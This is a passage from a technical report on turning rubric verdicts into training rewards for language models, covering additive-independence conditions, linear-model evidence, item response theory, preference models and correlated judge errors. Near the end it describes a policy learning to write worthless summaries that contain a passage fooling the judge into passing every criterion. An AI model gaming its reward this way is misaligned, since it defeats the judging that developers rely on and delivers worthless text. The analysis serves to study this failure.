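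With yes-or-no criteria, five are enough for a failure. Suppose a reader values criteria A to E at about 5, 10, 7, 12 and 14 points. Four pairs of combinations then tie exactly, and the reader settles the ties like this:

- A and C over D alone (12 points each);
- A and D over B and C (17 each);
- C and D over A and E (19 each);
- B and E over A, C and D (24 each).

These preferences are compatible with mutual preferential independence. But each criterion appears equally often among the preferred combinations and the rejected ones, so the two groups have the same total score under any weights, and the sum can't score the preferred combination higher in all four comparisons. This matters little in practice here, because the original points give the wrong order only in close calls. Criteria whose value changes sign or size with the context are a bigger concern for a developer. Fishburn suggests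 searching deliberately for violations and taking some confidence from finding none.

A weighted sum can rank texts by a strict order of priority. Suppose a reader thinks that no amount of plain wording, brevity or detail can make up for an unsupported claim. If the weight on "the trial record supports every claim" exceeds the total of the other weights, the sum ranks every supported summary above every unsupported one. Fishburn shows more generally that, on a finite set, for any strict order of priority among properties, some weighted sum gives the same ranking.

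### What a correct average requires

Training raises the average score, so the gaps between texts' scores also have to be right, and a strict priority doesn't ensure that. If the criterion on supported claims has a weight of 4 and the other three migraine criteria have a weight of 1 each, it outweighs them combined. But the policy that writes the false version 20% of the time and the trimmed version otherwise still averages 6.2, while the policy that always writes the long version averages 6. The weight on supported claims would have to be above 5 for the second policy to score higher.

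The condition for averages is *additive independence*. Fishburn introduces it with two gambles on income over two years. The first gives an even chance of $5,000 in both years or $100,000 in both. The second gives an even chance of $5,000 and then $100,000, or $100,000 and then $5,000. Each year has the same odds under both gambles, so any sum of yearly values gives both gambles the same average. He suspects that many people would prefer the second, which never leaves them poor in both years.

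The equivalent for texts is a choice between two policies. Half of the first policy's summaries are both accurate and complete, and the other half are neither. The second policy writes accurate but incomplete summaries half the time and complete but inaccurate ones otherwise. A weighted sum gives both policies the same average. The target agrees only if

U(1,1) + U(0,0) = U(1,0) + U(0,1)

where U is the target, the first number is 1 if the text is accurate and the second is 1 if it is complete. Rearranged, this says that gaining both properties is worth the gain from accuracy alone plus the gain from completeness alone. Fishburn proves that indifference between such even-chance pairs is necessary and sufficient for an additive target with any number of properties, provided that every combination of properties is possible.

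Properties of texts can violate this condition in either direction. Stating the number of people who felt sick and stating the percentage are partial substitutes, because a reader who has one gains less from the other. Accuracy and completeness are complements, because extra detail is more useful when it is true. Fishburn thinks the condition is more reasonable when the properties are of different kinds, but even then the value of one property can depend on another.

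Mutual preferential independence doesn't guarantee additive independence. It ensures an additive form only for the order of preferences, as *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* (2015) explains. Suppose each of two properties doubles the value of a text, so that the four combinations are worth 1, 2, 2 and 4. Counting the properties ranks the combinations correctly. But an equal mix of texts with both properties and texts with neither is worth 2.5 on average, while a text with exactly one property is worth 2, and the average count is 1 in both cases.

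Some formulas are less restrictive than a weighted sum. Keeney's *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (1971) derives forms that include the additive one as a special case, and discusses their use as approximations where the assumptions fail. The *multilinear* form, which *Multiattribute Utility Theory* (Abdellaoui and Gonzales, 2013) lists among the main alternatives, gives products of properties their own coefficients. For yes-or-no criteria, it can represent any target that depends only on the verdicts, but it needs one coefficient for every subset of criteria, which means more than a million for 20 criteria.

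### Accuracy and completeness

Suppose a question has a definite answer and the target has the values in the second column below. A false answer is slightly worse when it is complete, because the extra detail makes it more convincing or misleads the reader on more points.

| Answer | Target | Best additive fit | Target minus fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 1.0 | 0.825 | +0.175 |
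| Accurate, incomplete | 0.4 | 0.575 | −0.175 |
| False, complete | 0.0 | 0.175 | −0.175 |
| False, incomplete | 0.1 | −0.075 | +0.175 |

The fit minimises the squared error over the four kinds of answer, counted equally, so each property's weight is its average effect on the score. Accuracy adds 1.0 to a complete answer and 0.3 to an incomplete one, so its weight is 0.65. Completeness adds 0.6 to an accurate answer and subtracts 0.1 from a false one, so its weight is 0.25. The constant is −0.075.

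All four errors have the same size, which keeps the largest error as small as possible. The two sides of the condition for additive independence are 1.1 and 0.4, which differ by 0.7. With any additive formula, the sizes of the four errors must add up to at least 0.7, so the largest is at least 0.7/4 = 0.175 whatever the weights.

The fitted sum identifies the best answer and gets five of the six pairwise comparisons right. It misranks the two false answers, as does every sum with a positive weight on completeness. This error is harmless when the model can answer accurately. When it can't, only the two false answers are available, and the sum gives the higher score to the complete one, which is worse. Suppose half of the base model's false answers are complete. With β = 0.5 and the fitted weights, the best policy for the sum makes 62% of them complete, whereas the best policy for the target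 would make 45% complete.

The fitted weights also depend on the mix of answers. If half of the answers are complete, and completeness is unrelated to accuracy, the best weight on completeness rises to 0.53 when 90% of answers are accurate, which makes the mistake on false answers larger. When 10% are accurate, the best weight is −0.03. Weights fitted on easy questions may therefore be badly wrong for hard ones.

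Rewording a criterion helps more than changing its weight. If "is accurate and complete" replaces "is complete" and is worth 0.6 points, with 0.3 for accuracy and a constant of 0.1, the formula matches the target exactly in three cells and is off by 0.1 for the complete false answer. Adding detail to a false answer no longer raises its score, though it doesn't lower it either. Liu and colleagues used the same idea by rewarding short answers only if they were correct.

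### Why crude sums often predict well

Few targets will satisfy additive independence exactly, but a sum can predict a target well without it. Much of the evidence comes from psychology. Dawes and Corrigan compared human judges with weighted sums in five studies, with both predicting a numerical outcome from the same cues. For each study they also generated 10,000 sums with random weights, fixing only the sign of each weight so that every cue counted in the expected direction. The table gives correlations with the true outcome, averaged over judges and over random sums.

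| Outcome | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Value of an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

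In the first study, 29 clinical psychologists judged 861 patients from 11 personality scores. Both rows on grades cover the same 90 graduate students and 10 measures, with 80 judges in Illinois for one row and 41 in Oregon for the other. The faculty ratings cover 111 students, but the figure for judges comes from only 23 of those students. Random weights did at least as well as the judges every time. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) had reported this result earlier. Equal weights did better than random weights, and when applied to new cases for grades and faculty ratings, they also beat weights fitted by regression.

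The ellipse study is the most informative about the form of the sum. The experimenters computed each ellipse's value from its size i, eccentricity j and greyness k as ij + jk + ik. Every term in this formula is an interaction between two properties, yet an equally weighted sum of the three properties correlated with it at 0.97.

Dawes gives two reasons for such results. First, the cues were *conditionally monotone*, meaning that a higher value on any cue predicted a higher outcome whatever the values of the other cues. Second, different weighted sums of the same cues tend to be correlated. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80.

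He adds that the agreement between sums seems to hold as long as the cues are not negatively correlated. In the same example, if X and Y have a correlation of ρ, the two sums correlate at (4 + 5ρ)/(5 + 4ρ), which is 0.93 for ρ = 0.5, 0.50 for ρ = −0.5 and zero for ρ = −0.8. So the weights matter little for properties that good writers tend to achieve together, but a great deal for properties that conflict, as simplicity and factual accuracy did in *FactPICO*.

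Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing and coding the relevant cues but bad at combining them. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors' overall ratings of severity didn't predict how long patients survived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had coded from biopsies did. This is a fair argument for letting experts write and check criteria while a formula adds up the verdicts. The argument is weaker when the target is an expert's overall opinion of a text, because there is no later outcome to show that the expert combined the features badly.

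A high correlation can also hide a systematic error. In the accuracy and completeness example, the best additive fit correlates with the target at 0.89 over the four kinds of answer, and equal weights at 0.82. Both figures are higher than any in the four rows about people. Yet both sums always prefer the more complete of the two false answers, which is the worse one. The example violates conditional monotonicity, because completeness makes accurate answers better and false ones worse. Also, unlike a policy in training, the patients and students in these studies did not adapt to the formula that scored them.

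### When all criteria reflect one quality

A sum is easier to justify if the criteria are all signs of the same underlying quality, in the way that exam questions are signs of a student's ability. *Item response theory*, which test designers use to estimate ability from answers, makes this precise. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, apply it to rubrics under the name Rubric Response Theory (RRT). Each text has a quality z, and the probability that it meets criterion j is

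Pⱼ = F(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

where F is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The *difficulty* bⱼ is the quality at which half of the texts meet the criterion. The *discrimination* aⱼ, which is always positive, determines how sharply the probability rises around that point. The model also assumes that once we know a text's quality, its verdict on one criterion tells us nothing more about its verdict on another.

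Under these assumptions, the expected points total is the weighted average of the probabilities Pⱼ. Each Pⱼ rises with z, so the expected total does too, whatever the positive weights. Yazdani and colleagues show that if an update to the policy moves the whole distribution of quality upwards, the average points total can't fall. But points can rise while average quality falls, for example if many poor texts improve slightly and a few excellent ones get much worse.

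If F is the logistic curve, a fixed weighted sum is the right way to rank texts. The log odds of meeting criterion j are then aⱼ(z − bⱼ). When we multiply the probabilities of all the verdicts and take the logarithm, the verdicts and the unknown quality z appear together only in the term z × (a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ), where sⱼ is the verdict on criterion j. Ranking texts by estimated quality is therefore the same as ranking them by this sum, whose weights are the discriminations aⱼ. The difficulties bⱼ don't affect the order.

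RRT uses the cumulative curve of the normal distribution instead, and with that curve a criterion's difficulty affects the estimate of quality. For example, two criteria might both have a discrimination of 1, but half of average texts meet the first and about 2% meet the second. If quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a text that meets only the first criterion has an estimated quality of 0.43, and a text that meets only the second has 0.62. Equal points for the two criteria would give both texts the same reward. Yazdani and colleagues prove that, for this curve, no fixed assignment of points to criteria is the most informative at every level of quality if the criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination.

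However, a criterion can be important without being informative. Its points set how much it should count, while its discrimination measures how much it reveals about overall quality. For example, a warning about a rare but serious side effect may be a poor guide to how well written the rest of a summary is, yet still be the sentence a patient most needs. Estimated quality also rises a lot when a text passes a very hard criterion, so a mistaken pass by the judge can inflate the estimate.

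In the training experiments, a small network estimated difficulty and discrimination from the wording of the prompt and criterion, and GPT-5.5 judged eight answers per prompt. Over four sets of medical, scientific and general prompts, a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters met 75.1% of the criteria with RRT and 73.4% with ordinary GRPO on points. With the other two models, RRT was 0.2 points behind on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model and only 0.1 points ahead on Llama 3.1 8B. Yazdani and colleagues ran each condition only once, so differences of this size could be due to chance. The clearest practical benefit was that RRT needed less judging. It stayed within 0.1 points of fully judged GRPO when only the half of the criteria predicted to be most informative were judged.

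These scores are shares of criteria met, so they can't show that RRT's texts are better by the standard of the original task. With the 4-billion-parameter model, RRT also beat GRPO by 1.7 points on the weighted score that GRPO was trained to raise. This suggests that RRT learned more effectively from the same verdicts, perhaps because its rewards had fewer ties, but it doesn't show which formula is closer to the target.

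If a single quality underlies a text's verdicts, each verdict should be predictable from the others. Yazdani and colleagues tested this by holding one verdict back. Given one answer that met the held-back criterion and one that failed it, the other verdicts identified the answer that met it 65.8% of the time, against 50% by chance. So there is a common factor, but a fairly weak one. A plain average of the other verdicts did as well on this test as the full model, which fits Dawes's finding that weights matter little when all the cues point the same way.

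The assumption fails when criteria overlap or conflict. Pairs of criteria with similar wording agreed more often than the quality they both measure could explain, so counting both overstates the evidence. Criteria conflict if, for example, more accurate summaries tend to be harder to read. The criterion "uses plain words" then has negative discrimination on an accuracy scale, which the model rules out. Yazdani and colleagues suggest using several quality scales for rubrics with explicit trade-offs.

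RRT does not fix the problem in the accuracy and completeness example either. Its estimate of quality provably rises whenever an answer meets an additional criterion and the other verdicts stay the same, so RRT, like the weighted sum, gives a false answer a higher reward if it is complete than if it is incomplete.

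## How well do property scores predict an overall judgement?

A developer can test a list of properties before training on it by scoring a fixed set of texts on each property and checking how well the scores predict an overall judgement of the same texts. Prediction errors may arise because a weighted sum is the wrong way to combine the scores, but also because the list is incomplete or the judge misread some of the texts.

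People's overall judgements also differ, which limits how well any score can predict them. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading law exams, describes a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of one professor's grades was 0.58, and the reliability of the average of all 17 was 0.96. If each grade is the essay's true quality plus an independent error, a perfect measure of quality would correlate with the grades at the square root of their reliability, which is 0.76 for one professor and 0.98 for the average. A correlation of 0.7 would therefore be close to the maximum for predicting one professor's grades, but well below it for predicting the average. According to Nagl, studies of automatic graders for legal answers rarely report how much the human graders agree.

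### Fitting the weights to people's preferences

Earlier sections took the weights as given, but a developer can also estimate them from people's choices. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, did this in three steps:

1. A language model rates each answer from 1 to 10 on 13 properties, such as factuality, readability and whether the answer has enough detail. Each property has its own prompt. The length of the answer is a 14th feature.
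2. The researchers rescale every feature to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
3. A logistic regression learns one weight per feature from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other.

The fitted model is

P(people prefer text A to text B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁d₁ + … + w₁₄d₁₄)))

where dⱼ is A's score on feature j minus B's. The score of a single text is a weighted sum of its features, so this is the usual joint objective with weights taken from data.

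The baseline was a standard preference model, which gives each answer one overall score without using a list of properties. Both kinds of model were trained on 10,000 examples, either of people comparing an AI assistant's answers (the HH-RLHF dataset) or of replies in online forums (SHP). A small language model then wrote 16 answers to each test prompt, and each preference model selected the one it scored highest. The table shows how often Claude 2, standing in for human evaluators, preferred that answer to a random one of the 16. Flan-T5 is an open model with 3 billion parameters.

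| How the answer was picked | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Property scores from GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Property scores from Flan-T5 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Single overall score, fine-tuned Flan-T5 | 58.8% | 56.4% |

Flan-T5's figures have standard errors of 3 to 5 points, so its advantage on SHP could be due to chance, but its advantage on HH-RLHF is too large for that. The advantage may not come from splitting quality into parts. Claude's instructions listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, which are nearly the same as four of the 13 properties. Helpfulness is also close to an overall judgement. Picking answers by Flan-T5's helpfulness rating alone won 70.7% of the time on HH-RLHF, compared with 75.4% for six features and 74.2% for all 14. Most of the gain over the standard model therefore came from asking a language model for a rating instead of fine-tuning one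 on a modest number of preferences. A single-score model trained on much more data won 82.9% of the time on HH-RLHF and 61.9% on SHP, about as often as the property scores from GPT-3.5.

The fitted weights are a poor guide to what people value. When fitted to the same preferences, the weight on readability was +0.18 with GPT-3.5 as the rater and −0.12 with Flan-T5. Helpfulness had the largest weight with GPT-3.5, at 0.25, but only 0.04 with Flan-T5. Go and colleagues found that most of the features were positively correlated, and Dawes showed that the weights matter little for prediction in that case. Unreliable weights therefore do little harm while the texts stay fixed, but a developer who trained a policy on the Flan-T5 weights would be rewarding it for being hard to read.

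### Finding the features automatically

The 13 properties came from experts. Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, used language models to find properties instead. GPT-4o compared each text with five others and proposed properties that set it apart. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers added properties one at a time, choosing whichever most helped a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, predict the wording of the texts. This selection used 1,000 answers that people had preferred, but not the answers they had rejected. GPT-4 then rated new answers on the chosen properties, and a regression set the weights as before.

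The table gives the accuracy of the resulting models in predicting which of two new answers people preferred.

| Features | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| 14 from experts | 68.9% | 65.9% |
| 5 found automatically | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| 14 found automatically | 65.5% | 65.8% |
| 50 found automatically | 68.1% | 67.9% |

Going from 14 to 50 features raised accuracy on pairs by only two to three points, and it didn't help in picking the best of several answers. On SHP, the answer chosen with 14 features beat a random one 68.5% of the time, and the answer chosen with 50 features did so 55% of the time. Bravansky and colleagues give no standard errors for these rates, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, higher accuracy on pairs doesn't guarantee better choices among many texts.

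*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares a weighted sum of scores with a single overall reward model on held-out pairs. A reward model turns a prompt and an answer into a list of a few thousand numbers and combines them into one score. For each of 550,000 pairs, the researchers subtracted the rejected answer's numbers from the preferred answer's. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these differences varied most. Each direction gives a separate score for any text, and a weighted sum of 100 such scores replaces the single one. The researchers gave more weight to directions that correctly ranked a few labelled examples from each category of the test.

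The tests used RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and RPR, which covers specific qualities such as humour and scientific rigour. The third column shows the results when random directions, drawn by the better of two methods, replaced the ones from the analysis.

| Test and underlying model | Single score | Random directions | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B | 73.3% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
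| RewardBench, Llama 3 8B | 87.1% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| RPR, Gemma 2B | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| RPR, Llama 3 8B | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |

The decomposed models beat the single score every time, but they used 15 labelled examples per category on RewardBench and five on RPR, while the single score used none. With Gemma, random directions fitted with the same examples achieved about two thirds of the gain on RewardBench and slightly more on RPR. The first principal component alone scored 73.5% on RewardBench, almost the same as the single score. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from using different weights for different kinds of question, which supports rubrics with weights specific to each prompt. The result is weaker evidence about written criteria, because the components are directions in a model's internal numbers. Luo and colleagues matched some of them to qualities such as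 humour but did not examine most of them individually.

### Judging part by part or as a whole

The experiments so far compare different scoring models. A more direct test has the same judge assess the same texts with and without a list of criteria. Chen and colleagues call such a list, or rubric, analytic if it grades several broad dimensions, as the 1-to-10 ratings above do, and atomic if each item is a minimal yes-or-no question.

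Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested the atomic kind on answers to factual questions. The judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to say whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. An answer that was correct but left out part of the reference counted as partly supported. Zhang compared several sets of instructions, including these three:

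- split the candidate into claims and check each one against the reference;
- judge the candidate as a whole, bearing in mind correctness, completeness and unsupported detail;
- split the reference into claims and check whether the candidate covers each one.

The table gives the percentage of correct labels on two of the datasets, with 400 answers each. ASQA has ambiguous questions whose full answer has several parts, and the flawed candidates give only half of those parts. TruthfulQA has questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception, and the flawed candidates state that misconception.

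| Dataset and judge | Candidate's claims | Whole answer | Reference's claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 |
| ASQA, Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 | 81.0 | – |
| ASQA, GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| ASQA, Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 | 69.8 | 86.8 |
| TruthfulQA, Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 |
| TruthfulQA, Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5 | 94.5 | – |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 97.3 |
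| TruthfulQA, Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3 | 93.0 | 95.5 |

On ASQA, judging the whole answer was 7 to 16 points more accurate than checking the candidate's claims, probably because checking claims does not reveal what an answer leaves out. The migraine summary without its sentence about feeling sick would pass such a check, because every remaining claim is true. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete ASQA answers when it checked their claims. Adding completeness to the instructions didn't close the gap in a smaller test. On TruthfulQA, judging the whole answer was slightly less accurate than checking claims, though the difference was statistically significant only for Sonnet and Gemini.

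Splitting the reference into claims produces something very like a prompt-specific rubric, since each claim becomes a text property to check for, such as "states that …". This method was the most accurate on ASQA, beating the holistic judgement by 12.5 to 21.3 points while using 28–29% more tokens. So a judge can do better with a list than without one if the list covers what the target requires.

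The ASQA test favours checking the reference's claims, however. Zhang made the incomplete answers by cutting the reference's list of answers in half, so counting the missing items is almost the same as reading off the correct label. When Zhang labelled 60 of the answers by hand, nine that the test counted as incomplete seemed good enough to count as supported. The order reversed under this looser standard. Checking the candidate's claims gave 54 or 55 correct labels, judging the whole gave 52 or 53, and checking the reference's claims gave 50 to 52. The differences are tiny and only one person labelled the answers, but the reversal makes sense because a method that penalises every omission agrees less with a lenient reader than with a strict one.

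### Rubric scores and comparisons in legal work

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers recovered an intended order of quality far better by comparing texts than by scoring them with rubrics. The average correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. These figures depend a lot on the study's design, so they are weaker evidence against rubrics than they seem.

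The researchers took 30 tasks from a collection written by former corporate lawyers, such as drafting a client email or listing the conflicts between trial documents. Each task had an expert rubric that gave points for good features and deducted them for faults such as invented material. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote texts at three levels, as instructed: excellent, good or intermediate in depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience, assessed the texts. For a given task, a lawyer either scored one text from each level with the rubric or compared the three texts in pairs, but never both. The median assessment took 4.7 minutes with the rubric and 1.9 minutes with pairwise comparison.

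Yang and colleagues pooled the results for each task before computing the correlations, which magnifies the gap between the methods. Individual comparisons ranked the text from the higher level above the other 66.9% of the time, and individual rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. Each pair of levels in each task had about 17 judgements. If 17 independent judgements are each right 66.9% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. At 54.2%, the majority is right about 64% of the time. There are also only three levels to rank, so swapping two neighbours lowers a task's correlation from 1 to 0.5. Comparison does have a real advantage, but the difference of about 13 percentage points per judgement represents it more fairly than the correlations of 0.908 and 0.150.

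Length accounts for much of that advantage. The text from the higher level was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons. In a follow-up, Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker text so that it was longer than the excellent one, and 12 of the lawyers compared 300 such pairs. Their preference for the excellent text fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps a text as much as being shorter hurts it, we can write the two figures as 50 + Q + L and 50 + Q − L, where L is the effect of length and Q the effect of everything else. This gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so about 66% of the lawyers' original margin above 50% is associated with length. With length balanced, they would have chosen the excellent text 57% of the time, which isn't far above the 54.2% for rubric scores. Some of the length effect may be legitimate, since a more thorough analysis takes more words. The lawyers did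 not repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed, so the 57% and 54.2% aren't strictly comparable.

These rubrics also did badly because most of their criteria could not tell the levels apart. When the researchers compared texts from different levels on a single criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties, perhaps because the rubrics barely covered qualities such as nuance and willingness to take a position. The problem is a missing property, not the use of a sum, so different rubrics might have done better.

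The study's two methods also differ in two ways. With the rubric, lawyers score single texts on listed criteria, whereas in the comparison method they judge pairs as a whole. People may find it easier to say which of two texts is better than to rate one on its own. Finding out which difference matters would require lawyers to also give single texts an overall mark and compare pairs criterion by criterion.

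Nagl discusses this result and still recommends rubrics for law exams, because a student can contest an individual verdict but can do little with an overall preference. Nagl's review also finds that a task-specific rubric improves an automatic grader's agreement with human graders more than anything else. Both results can hold because a rubric can make graders agree and still omit some of what makes one text better than another.

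### The halo effect

Good agreement between property scores and an overall judgement can also be misleading. In the *halo effect*, a rater's overall impression of a text influences the scores they give its separate properties. Someone who likes a summary may give it a high score for accuracy without checking the facts. The property scores then predict the overall judgement because they partly repeat it.

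Property scores can predict an overall judgement very well even when they contain no information about the properties. Suppose a rater cannot tell whether a text has any of ten properties and bases each score on the overall impression plus independent random error. Each score has a variance of 1 and correlates with the impression at only 0.5, so the impression accounts for 0.25 of the variance and error for the other 0.75. Averaging the ten scores cuts the error variance to 0.075, and the average correlates with the impression at 0.5/√(0.25 + 0.075) = 0.88.

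Language models may do the same. Go and colleagues print some of GPT-3.5's ratings for answers to a question about the Mona Lisa. One answer says that it is a painting in the Louvre attributed to Leonardo da Vinci, and scores 0.88 standard deviations above average for readability. Another calls it a 16th-century Italian portrait by Gian Lorenzo Bernini, and scores 1.04 below average. Both answers are short and plain, but the second is false. The falsehood seems to have lowered the readability score, even though readability had its own prompt. One example proves little, and positive correlations between properties can also arise because good writers do many things well.

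A developer can look for a halo by editing one property and rescoring the text. If we replace the true ending of the migraine summary with the false one, in equally plain words, the score for plain words should not change. A developer can also have different people give the property scores and the overall judgement. *JudgmentBench* did this within each task, so a lawyer's overall verdict could not influence the same lawyer's rubric scores and inflate the agreement between them. This may partly explain why its rubrics look worse than those in other studies.

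### Criteria as noisy votes

A halo also makes the errors in different scores correlated, because the same mistaken impression affects all of them. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analyses how much this matters. Each criterion votes on which of two texts is better, coded as +1 or −1, and the judge decides by the weighted sum of the votes. If the correct answer is Y, also +1 or −1, then criterion k's vote is on average μₖY, where μₖ is the criterion's edge over guessing. An edge of 0.2 means the criterion is right 60% of the time. The rest of the vote is noise, and Σ is the table of variances and covariances of this noise across criteria.

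The accuracy of the sum then depends on the ratio

(w·μ)² / (wᵀΣw)

The ratio is the square of the total edge divided by the variance of the total noise. Shen and colleagues prove that if the noise has suitably thin tails, the probability of a wrong verdict is at most exp(−ratio/2).

For n equally weighted criteria with the same edge μ, noise variance σ² and correlation ρ between the noise of any two, the ratio becomes

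nμ² / (σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

A criterion with an edge of 0.2 has a noise variance of 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. Twenty such criteria give a ratio of 0.8/0.96 = 0.83 if their errors are uncorrelated, and 0.8/(0.96 × 6.7) = 0.12 if the correlation is 0.3. The proven bound is useless at these ratios because it only limits the error rate to 66% and 94%, while guessing gives 50%. If the total noise is roughly normal, the accuracy is approximately the share of a standard normal distribution below the square root of the ratio, and the table uses this approximation.

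| Criteria | Ratio, uncorrelated | Accuracy | Ratio, correlation 0.3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.21 | 68% | 0.09 | 62% |
| 20 | 0.83 | 82% | 0.12 | 64% |
| 100 | 4.17 | 98% | 0.14 | 64% |

A single criterion is right 60% of the time. If the criteria's errors are correlated, adding 19 more raises this to only 64%, and adding even more can't raise it above 65%, because the ratio can't exceed μ²/(σ²ρ) = 0.14. This may be why Go and colleagues' list predicted no better with 14 features than with six. A criterion helps if it is right more often than wrong and its errors differ from those of the others.

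Shen and colleagues used this idea to build a procedure for writing rubrics. A language model drafts criteria after seeing the prompt and eight sample answers. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, the model splits it into finer ones, since a criterion that most answers meet can't separate them. The procedure discards criteria that overlap with others or that favour answers by Llama 3 8B over those by the stronger GPT-4o. It stops after 15 rejections, and by then an average rubric has grown from about 7 criteria to 20.

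The final step reduces the weights of criteria whose scores move together. If the edges were known, the best weights would be proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. They aren't known, so the procedure uses weights proportional to Σ^(−1/2) times a column of ones. If the errors of two criteria correlate at 0.9 and a third criterion is independent of both, the procedure's relative weights are 0.73, 0.73 and 1.0. If all three are equally informative, the best weights would be 0.53, 0.53 and 1.0, so the procedure removes only part of the double counting. It also estimates Σ from unlabelled texts, which don't show whether two criteria agree because they share a mistake or because both are right.

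The table shows how often the judge chose the better of two answers. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers to questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. PPE has about 10,000 pairs labelled with people's preferences.

| Method | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Rubric written from the prompt | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
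| Rubric written from prompt and samples | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Splitting and filtering, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| The same, with reduced weights for overlap | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Simply asking a model for a rubric made both judges less accurate than using no rubric. On JudgeBench, accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing, possibly because generic criteria often gave both answers the same score and ties counted as errors. Splitting and filtering a rubric written with sample answers raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.5 points, and the reduced weights added another 2.5 to 3.7. Weights that a language model chose were only 0.9 to 1.3 points behind the reduced ones.

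On JudgeBench, the full procedure scored 17.7 points higher than GPT-4o without a rubric, in large part because half of its sample answers came from a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. With samples from GPT-4o alone, it scored 62.3% instead of 73.3%. JudgeBench questions have correct answers, and Gemini's samples probably helped by containing them. The judge without a rubric didn't have this help. Correct solutions matter less on PPE, where the labels are people's preferences. There the full procedure gained 6.6 points over no rubric with GPT-4o and 4.0 with Llama.

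## Why can the agreement break down under optimisation?

A weighted sum can predict overall judgements well on a fixed set of texts and still be a poor training objective, because training changes which texts the policy writes. The sum is a more reliable objective if it agrees with those judgements on every possible text rather than only on average.

### Agreement on every text

Suppose the joint objective S and the target U differ by at most ε on every text the policy could write. Then choosing the text with the highest S loses at most 2ε in U. To prove this, let a be the text with the highest S and b the text with the highest U.

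1. U(a) ≥ S(a) − ε, because S and U differ by at most ε on a.
2. S(a) ≥ S(b), because no text has a higher S than a.
3. S(b) ≥ U(b) − ε, because S and U differ by at most ε on b.

Together, these give U(a) ≥ U(b) − 2ε. The same proof applies to policies, because a policy's two average scores also differ by at most ε, and a KL penalty subtracts the same amount from both.

In the accuracy and completeness example, the best additive fit was within 0.175 of the target for all four kinds of answer, so choosing the answer with the highest sum can lose at most 0.35. The actual loss is 0.1 if only the two false answers are available, and zero otherwise.

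The difficulty is that ε is the largest error on any text, including texts that nobody has seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) rejects assuming such a bound because in many realistic cases the optimised score is wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations. If the score and the target both range from 0 to 1, the error can't exceed 1, but with ε = 1 the guarantee rules nothing out.

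Average agreement on a sample gives no such bound. Suppose one in 100,000 of the base model's summaries is worthless but contains a passage that makes the judge pass it on every criterion. Its score is 1 and its target value is 0. Every other summary has a score and a target value of 0.5. The average error is then 0.00001, and a developer who checks 1,000 summaries has a 1% chance of finding a bad one. But the bad summaries score highest, so a policy trained without a penalty should end up writing only those.

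A KL penalty delays this, but fails rather suddenly as its weight β is reduced. According to the formula for the best policy, the bad summary makes up 0.15% of the policy's texts at β = 0.1, 18% at β = 0.05 and 99% at β = 0.03.

### Agreement on average

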